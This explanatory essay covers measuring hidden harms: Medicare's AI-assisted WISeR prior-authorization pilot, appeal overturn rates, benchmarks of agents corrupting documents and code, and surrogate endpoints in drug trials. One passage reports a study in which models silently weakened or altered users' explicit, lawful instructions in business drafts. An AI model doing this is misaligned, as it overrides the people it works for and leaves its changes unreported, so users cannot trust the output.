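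Prior authorization can save money, and software can make it faster. Medicare tested it for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips, saved about $650 million over four years and then extended it nationwide. In 2025 the median response time for a non-urgent request was about a day, a speed KFF attributes partly to AI and electronic filing.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government itself pays doctors and hospitals, has required prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Six technology companies review the authorization requests with the help of AI. A human clinician must review every denial (Hanson, *AI Companies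 Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, chose services it considers prone to fraud and waste. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted. The savings may be small at first, because most of the spending on these services and its growth come from skin substitutes, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that this growth largely reflects rising prices.

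The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS's payment rules, a company can be paid for a denial if the request did not meet Medicare's criteria and no resubmission or appeal has overturned the denial. CMS also scores the companies on speed and accuracy, but a low score reduces their pay by only 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

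The same records show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. It may have refused care that patients needed, or doctors may have requested many treatments that Medicare shouldn't cover. A high approval rate could be just as hard to interpret. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

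Delays are easier to measure. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but in February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures once completed in about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that some doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson points out that CMS's letters to the companies don't establish whether patients lost necessary care or how they fared afterwards.

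Congress has had to vote on the pilot without that information. In June a group of House Democrats complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data, and asked when it would share the results of its first audit (Becker's Payer Issues, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In July the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

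### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, covers only the decisions that patients chose to appeal, but critics of insurers sometimes treat it as the error rate for all decisions. Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit allege a 90% error rate for nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long patients would need nursing care. They base that figure on patients winning about 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Whether or not it does, the outcomes of appeals alone don't establish its error rate, which makes this another instance of the selective labels problem.

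Let e be the share of denials that are wrong, w the chance that a wrongly denied patient appeals, and r the chance that a rightly denied patient appeals. If every appeal reaches the correct answer, then

overturn rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r).

The overturn rate is the number of successful appeals divided by the number of all appeals. It equals the error rate if wrongly denied and correctly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. If wrongly denied patients appeal more often, as one would expect, the overturn rate is higher than the error rate.

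Here are two invented systems, each with 10,000 denials:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 800 (80%) | 800 (16%) |
| Appeals against correct denials | 200 (2.2%) | 200 (4%) |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 200 | 4,200 |

System B makes five times as many errors and leaves 21 times as many uncorrected. Its patients may be sicker, or its letters may not explain how to appeal. Publishing the share of denials that patients appeal would not distinguish the two systems, since it is 10% for both. If these were two WISeR companies with the same mix of procedures, each would have 9,200 denials that were not overturned and could earn the same amount, unless CMS found B's errors some other way.

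Appeal results give only a very wide range for the share of coverage denials that are wrong. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials and upheld about 2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

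A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have added a missing record. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to reverse denials sooner. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic check, which could help explain their lower overturn rates. ASHE reports overturn rates from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation. The gap could come from differences in how often insurers make errors, who appeals, or how each insurer handles appeals.

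Appeals help the people who win them, and even one appeal can expose a faulty rule, as the Australian tribunal's rulings did. But the number of appeals can't show how many other people the rule has harmed.

### Re-examining a random sample

A better way to estimate the error rate is to draw decisions at random and re-examine each one in full, whether or not anyone has complained. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, all from one week in June 2019. Billing experts checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules. A doctor read the records for cases that required medical judgement, and a panel of three doctors then discussed any case where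 the first doctor thought the treatment was necessary or wanted other opinions.

The investigators estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rules contain no such limit.

By comparison, about 75% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded between 2014 and 2016. If both figures described the same denials, the formula would imply that wrongly denied patients were about 20 times as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and the 75% includes appeals over payments, but the appeal success rate was still far above the error rate.

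The insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that insurers had approved 95% of requests and that the investigators objected to only 33 of 247 denials (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). Both points are compatible with the findings. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about 0.65% of all requests. The investigators projected about 85,000 wrongly denied requests a year for the 15 insurers they studied. Insurers reversed only about 3% of their prior authorization denials (Advisory Board, 2022), so most of the errors stood.

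The insurers have a better defence in some cases. They had applied their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and Medicare's guidance did not make clear whether they could. That ambiguity limits how clearly a re-examination can judge those decisions.

Many of the wrongful payment refusals happened because staff had overlooked a document or misunderstood a rule, which are mistakes that automation might prevent. Others came from badly programmed software, which can repeat one mistake many times. One insurer found that a single software fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. But once someone finds such a fault, the insurer can search for every affected case and correct them together, which is much harder with the scattered mistakes of a tired reviewer.

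This kind of review takes time and money. The watchdog published its results in April 2022, almost three years after the decisions. With about 250 cases, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about two. If fully re-examining a case cost $500 (an invented figure), re-examining 1,000 would cost $500,000. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so one sample of 1,000 could cover all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials of 2024 at about 12 cents per denial. Separate estimates of the same precision for 20 insurers would cost $10 million.

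A much smaller sample would reveal a very bad system. If 93% of MiDAS's automated findings were wrong from the start, a random sample of 30 from the first month would have contained about 28 errors.

To find the error in Robodebt bills, reviewers would have needed payslips or bank statements, while these still existed, as well as the agency's own file. With only the file, anyone who accepted income averaging would have approved the arithmetic behind every bill. The sample of decisions under review should also include approvals as well as denials. Otherwise, a company that approved everything, as Innovaccer planned to do at first, would have a perfect record however much unnecessary treatment Medicare paid for.

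A wrong denial is a latent fault, but its effect on the patient's health is an open outcome. To measure that effect, CMS would have to follow patients in the WISeR states and compare their health with that of similar patients elsewhere. The comparison should include patients whose doctors never made a request, because some doctors may stop offering a treatment if approval takes too long, and their patients will not appear among the denials or appeals.

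## Documents and software edited by agents

If an agent changes a figure by mistake while reorganising a document, nobody is notified, and the owner may rely on the document for months before anyone finds the error. The error is a latent fault, present from the time of the edit, so a reviewer could find it on the first day by comparing the old and new versions line by line. But that could take longer than doing the edit by hand, which would leave little reason to delegate it.

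### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents a way to measure such damage without anyone having to write a correct answer for comparison. In its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, from Microsoft Research, a language model carries out an edit and then, in a separate session, follows an instruction to reverse it. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single list in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so any difference is damage.

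The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and musical notation. In the main test, 19 models each made ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits) on documents of up to about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words.

A separate program for each field scores how much of the meaning survives. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

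The table shows five models' scores, where 100 means an undamaged document. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
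| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

The three strongest models ended with an average score of 75, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting a quarter of the content. One wrong quantity can cost many points, so this score doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Weaker models lost points mostly by deleting content, while the strongest lost them mostly by introducing errors into content they kept. An owner is less likely to notice a wrong number than a missing page.

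A few large failures account for about 80% of the total loss, and many other round trips were nearly perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in roughly one round trip in 20, so an owner who checked one round trip at random would probably conclude that the model was safe to use.

Laban and colleagues also warn that a short test can mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Such large changes were unusual. Across all 19 models, the rankings after two edits and after 20 have a correlation of 0.97, so a short test is a good way to choose a model. It is less useful for predicting how much damage to expect. GPT-5.4 finished at 71.5, but it would have finished at 56 if it had kept 94.3% of its score on every round trip.

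Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000. In the main test, it scored 71.5 without software tools for reading files and running code, and 68.3 with them.

### What a round trip can miss

Some mistakes disappear when the model reverses the edit. If it files a train ticket under "food" while splitting the accounts, merging the files puts the ticket back, and the model still gets a perfect score. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100, though the researchers checked that the models were attempting the edits. But a round trip contains two edits, so a single edit probably does less damage than the table suggests.

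Microsoft's later post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, says that the benchmark does not measure task success or what happens to users. It adds that the models had basic tools, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how much such checks help. It also points out that Python code lost less than 1% on average over the 20 edits.

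The models in this test date from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer models have been tested for a related fault, knowingly writing something other than what the user asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 43% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, Gemini 4 Neon in 14%, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12%.

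Some of these changes may have been sensible, and a lawyer might have suggested them too, but the user doesn't know about them. If a supplier has agreed on payment within 15 days and the model writes "within a reasonable period, normally 15 days", the supplier may not notice until a customer pays late. AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 such changes, and about three quarters of the answers contained an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement. Asking is therefore worthwhile, but the user first has to suspect that something was changed.

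Software can prevent some damage by limiting what an agent may change. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) turns each request into a contract that lists the permitted edits, and saves only the exact version it has previewed. The researchers deliberately introduced faults while models edited scientific documents, and the system saved none of them in 144 runs. These limits protect text outside the permitted edits but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't establish that the new text is correct. The system would still save a wrong number in a sentence the agent was allowed to rewrite.

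### Repairs that rewrite too much

Python code survived the round trips almost intact, but models can still change far more of it than a task requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions and broke each one with one or two small changes, so they knew that the smallest possible repair was to reverse those changes. In one example, correcting a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version also passed all five.

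On average, the models changed about 20% more of the function than necessary. When the researchers asked them to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the excess fell to 13%, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 made small repairs even without the request.

Extra code can be useful, since a check for faulty input may prevent a crash later. But someone has to read it before approving the change, and developers who later work on the function have to understand it. Three experienced developers compared pairs of successful repairs without knowing which model had made them, and they nearly always found the smaller one easier to review.

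### Asking other developers to extend the code

Code is maintainable if people can easily change it later, and the most direct way to measure this is to have somebody else change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second phase, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

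There was no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of the resulting code. In the first phase, the median completion time was 31% shorter with AI. That saving is less certain than the second-phase result because the AI users already liked working with AI, whereas the second phase was randomised.

This is good evidence against a large hidden harm, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. About half the participants took part in the second phase. If they were split evenly, a difference had to be at least about two thirds of a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each solution also went through just one further change, so the trial could not detect problems that build up over many changes.

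Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when AI assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. Developers have since moved to agents that write whole features. Many maintainers of that code will also have agents, which could make untidy code easier to change than it was for the trial's participants.

### Projects that adopt coding agents

Other researchers have followed real projects for months, comparing the change in each project after it adopts an AI tool with the change in similar projects that haven't. Every month, a program called SonarQube scans the code, counts warnings about possible faults, and calculates "cognitive complexity", which rises when code has many branches or conditions nested inside each other.

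*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Development sped up at first, but warnings and code complexity also rose substantially. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied projects that adopted agents that work by themselves. In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, developers added 77% more lines of code a month, while warnings rose by 18% and complexity by 35%.

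Larger programs naturally contain more warnings and branches, so growth could explain some of this. The researchers adjusted for project size, and their second group gives another reason to doubt that growth explains everything. In projects that were already using an AI editor, the agent did not significantly increase the amount of code added, but complexity still rose by 43%.

The way a team sets up its agent may affect how much complexity grows after adoption. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects by how thoroughly they had configured their AI tools with instruction files stored alongside the code. After the projects adopted agents, complexity rose by 53% in those with the least developed setup and by 27% in the others. Teams that write careful instructions are probably careful in other ways too, so the files may explain only part of the difference.

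Complexity can be measured early, but none of these three studies recorded what later changes cost. Borg and colleagues cite research linking poor scores on a similar measure to higher maintenance costs and more defects. That link may be weaker or stronger when agents do the maintenance, much as a promise to pay was worth less when an AI had obtained it.

### Making an agent live with its own code

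Benchmarks can reveal some of these delayed problems sooner. In most coding tests, the agent receives a complete description of the task and never returns to its code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) instead has the agent write a program, then repeatedly changes the requirements and has the agent extend its own code. Hidden tests check only how the program behaves, so the agent has to choose its own design and build on it in later rounds.

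Suppose an agent has to write a program that reads one type of file. It can build that file type into every part of the program, or it can keep the file-reading code separate. Both designs pass the first test, so the difference appears only when the next request adds four more types. The agent must then rewrite the first design or copy the same code four times, while the second design needs only a small addition.

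This works because a poor design is there from the first day, so evaluators can expose it without waiting a year. But they have to guess what users will ask for next, and a design that handles the benchmark's requests well may be poorly suited to a real company's.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

A software company has more realistic data, because its developers keep working on the same code for years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

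Ten months later, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each user's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was also due to AI.

To see whether quality had suffered, He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. That share fell slightly, which suggests that the new code did not often break the product right away, since developers would then have had to undo much more of it. The researchers claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

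The number of reverts can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. The researchers estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, AI users opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to open 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now open 1,800, including 28 reverts. The share would fall from 2% to under 1.6%, but the team would have eight more failures to deal with.

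When output is growing, the delay makes the share of reverted changes look even lower. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always six months after merging them, and output doubles every six months. This month's reverts are 2% of the changes merged six months ago, when output was half as large, so they appear to be only 1% of this month's output. At this company, the use of AI rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so most of the AI-written changes had been in use for less than six months.

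Developers can also revert only the faults that somebody notices, and people at this company were checking code less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. They may catch many faults, but the study doesn't measure how many.

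*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for AI-written ones. Among developers it classes as operators of agent fleets, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

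Even when developers notice a fault, they often write a correction instead of undoing the change, especially if other code already depends on it. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. The added fixes may have repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time for, and the researchers had no records to separate the two. But developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

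The revert figures also don't connect each revert to the change it undid. They record who opened the revert, who may not be the person whose code failed. A company could learn more by counting how many of the changes it merged in one month it had undone or corrected after six months, separately for code written with and without AI. This count would still miss faults that nobody had found and code that works but is hard to change.

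### From code to releases and users

Counting reverts measures failures, but a company also wants to know whether the extra code produced anything useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

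The gains shrank at every stage from writing code to releasing it. Developers who had adopted all the main types of tool, including agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and released 1.3 times as many finished versions for users to install.

The researchers think people are the bottleneck, because humans still have to review the code and decide what to release. That fits He and colleagues' finding that reviewers were overloaded at the company they studied. The 30% increase in releases understates the benefit to users if each release now contains more improvements than before, but it could overstate the benefit if developers are releasing software that nobody wants.

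Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether people were using the new software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by downloads or ratings, did not. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

Those apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. Total use might also stay flat even if every app improved, because people have only so much time to spend on apps. Much of the software that companies write never reaches a marketplace, because only their own staff use it.

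## Heart-rhythm drugs and the debate over surrogate endpoints

Surrogate endpoints are early measurements that medical researchers use in place of the outcomes patients care about. The best-known warning about them comes from a trial of heart-rhythm drugs in the late 1980s.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats often cause no symptoms, but people who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths.

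### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested that idea in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry in a trial database, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour.

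All the patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them an active drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which. This design tested the surrogate under the most favorable conditions, because the drug had already suppressed extra beats in every patient assigned to take it.

In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final report, published in 1991, counted the deaths over an average of ten months:

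| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths "highly significant". The counts imply that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.7) and caused roughly 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

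Milder problems such as fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the deaths. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people. They went on testing moricizine, which was also dangerous. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not.

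Doctors who prescribed these drugs outside the trial could hardly have noticed the harm. They saw the extra beats disappear, and when a patient died, they could easily attribute the death to the earlier heart attack. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. That number can only be a rough extrapolation, because ordinary medical practice has no placebo group.

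Doctors may also have applied CAST's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they stopped using the drug in people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### Prentice's conditions

In the same month that CAST stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under his definition, a measure qualifies only if testing whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

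Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. P(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate. Statisticians usually turn Prentice's definition into four conditions, the first three of which appear in similar notation in Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*:

1. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the outcome.
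2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate is related to the outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that two patients who each have five extra beats an hour have the same risk of dying, even if only one of them is on a drug. Promises to pay failed this condition at the Chinese lender, because borrowers were less likely to keep a promise they had made to an AI.

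The condition also means that a surrogate can be valid for comparing some treatments but not others. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs. Similarly, records of how much people smoke could help compare two anti-smoking courses, but not two pills meant to prevent lung cancer.

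He also considers whether a screening trial could count women diagnosed with advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. "Advanced" would have to be defined broadly enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrowly enough that women with it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A definition that meets one requirement may well fail the other.

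The interval cancer rate, the main outcome of the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, has a similar weakness. Early treatment of the extra cancers found with AI may prevent some deaths many years later among women who never had an interval cancer, and the interval cancer rate would not reflect that benefit.

The fourth condition is hard to check. Researchers need a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome for the treatments in question, and if they have one, they no longer need the surrogate. They must also show that there is no difference, and a small trial can easily miss a real one. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no measures.

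Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify. He pointed to a large trial in which a prevention programme improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### How a surrogate can mislead

Diagrams of cause and effect help to explain why a surrogate fails. In the table, an arrow means "affects".

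| Situation | Arrows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal surrogate | treatment → surrogate → outcome | A drug clears an infection, and the patient recovers because the infection is gone |
| Effect that bypasses the surrogate | treatment → surrogate → outcome; treatment → outcome | A cancer drug shrinks the tumour but also damages the heart |
| Surrogate off the causal path | treatment → surrogate; disease → surrogate; disease → outcome | A painkiller lowers the fever of a patient with pneumonia but leaves the infection untreated |
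| Common cause | treatment → surrogate → outcome; frailty → surrogate; frailty → outcome | Frail patients respond differently to a drug and are also more likely to die |

Suppressing extra heartbeats was expected to improve survival, so the drugs in CAST must have affected survival in some other way. The extra beats may also have been mostly a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case suppressing them would have done little good even with a harmless drug. The death counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and both may be true.

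Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe another problem, which they consider arguably the most important. Doctors see the surrogate and change the treatment in response. For example, if a drug fails to clear a breast tumour before surgery, the patient may get stronger drugs afterwards. Patients given a worse first treatment can then survive as long as those given a better one, even if the surrogate is perfect. Similarly, human callers at the Chinese lender took over the debts that the AI had failed to collect and recovered most of the missing money.

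### A numerical surrogate paradox

In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even if the treatment has no side effects. Yin and colleagues give an example with invented probabilities for a heart-rhythm drug. The table converts these probabilities into numbers of patients, with 1,000 in each group.

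| Patients in each group | Rhythm controlled without drug | Rhythm controlled with drug | Survivors without drug | Survivors with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug affects survival only by changing the heart rhythm, and controlling the rhythm improves every patient's chance of survival. Fragile patients have a 98% chance of surviving if their rhythm is controlled and no chance if it isn't. For robust patients, control raises the chance from 98% to 99%.

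The drug triples the number of patients with a controlled rhythm but causes 49 extra deaths. It brings the rhythm of 679 robust patients under control, though they hardly need it, and saves about seven of them. It also disturbs the rhythm of 57 fragile patients, nearly all of whom die. A doctor who can't tell the two types apart sees only that far more patients have a controlled rhythm.

Checking Prentice's fourth condition would reveal the problem. Among patients whose rhythm is not controlled, 97% survive without the drug and about 10% survive with it, because most of the uncontrolled patients in the drug group are fragile. But researchers would need to know who died on the drug to make that comparison, and surrogates are used to avoid waiting for that information.

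Yin and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs only the surrogate results from the new trial, plus earlier data on untreated patients. It assumes the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Researchers must also know from other sources how much survival would improve if everyone's surrogate changed from bad to good. If that improvement exceeds a certain threshold, the paradox is impossible.

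In the example, the threshold is the share of treated patients whose rhythm stays uncontrolled (7.0%) plus the share of untreated patients who have a controlled rhythm and survive (30.2%). The improvement would have to exceed 37.2 percentage points but is only 30.1, so the test correctly gives no reassurance. The test's main weakness is its assumption about how the treatment works. Using it would not have protected the patients in CAST if the drugs harmed them in some way unrelated to the extra beats.

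### From patients to whole trials

Researchers often defend a surrogate by showing that patients who score better on it live longer. This correlation helps a doctor predict how a patient will fare, but it doesn't show that a treatment which improves the surrogate will lengthen lives, because healthier patients may both score better and live longer.

Comparing many randomised trials is more informative. Each trial provides an estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and another of its effect on the outcome. Suppose four trials improved a surrogate by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points and improved survival by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Researchers could then predict that a similar new drug that improved the surrogate by 12 points would improve survival by about 2.4 points. If the survival gains had instead been 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, the effect on the surrogate would not help predict the effect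 on survival, even if patients with better surrogate values lived longer in every trial.

The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that is explained by effects on the surrogate. It is 1 for the first set of trials and 0 for the second. Buyse and colleagues describe two real examples from breast cancer.

In the first, the surrogate was whether drug treatment before surgery made the tumour disappear completely. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared had a 56% lower rate of events such as recurrence or death. But R² between trials was only 0.03, so a drug's effect on the tumours barely predicted its effect on later events. Critics pointed out that 12 trials are few and that the treatments varied a lot. Those are good reasons to doubt that the true R² is so low, but they don't show that the surrogate works.

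The second example is early, HER2-positive breast cancer, which targeted drugs can treat. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Eight trials with 21,480 patients gave an R² of 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so a good surrogate could halve the wait for a trial's results.

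Even a well-tested surrogate can become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers compared treatments' effects on survival with their effects on the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. An analysis of ten older trials gave an R² of 0.98, but a later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues think better treatments for patients whose cancer has grown may explain part of the drop. The relationship may also not hold for a new type of drug, because it may affect survival in ways the older drugs did not.

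### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept. Since 1992 it has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial doesn't show that they do.

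The policy was a response to the HIV epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for drug trials to finish. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is also one of the most successful surrogates. The virus causes the disease and the drugs act directly on the virus, so viral load is close to the ideal surrogate in the table. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit accelerated approval with getting HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib to patients early. They also note that the FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as evidence for full approval, because many studies link it to fewer heart attacks and strokes.

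Defenders of the policy point out that patients also die because of delays. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added a total of 263,000 years to the lives of 911,000 patients by 2022. The average gain was about three and a half months, but the gains were probably very uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 of them and no such evidence for 30, while the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33.

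Another study followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life after more than five years. The FDA had given full approval to 63%, while 22% had left the market and 15% still had trials in progress. At least nine of the 46 therefore received full approval without evidence of either benefit.

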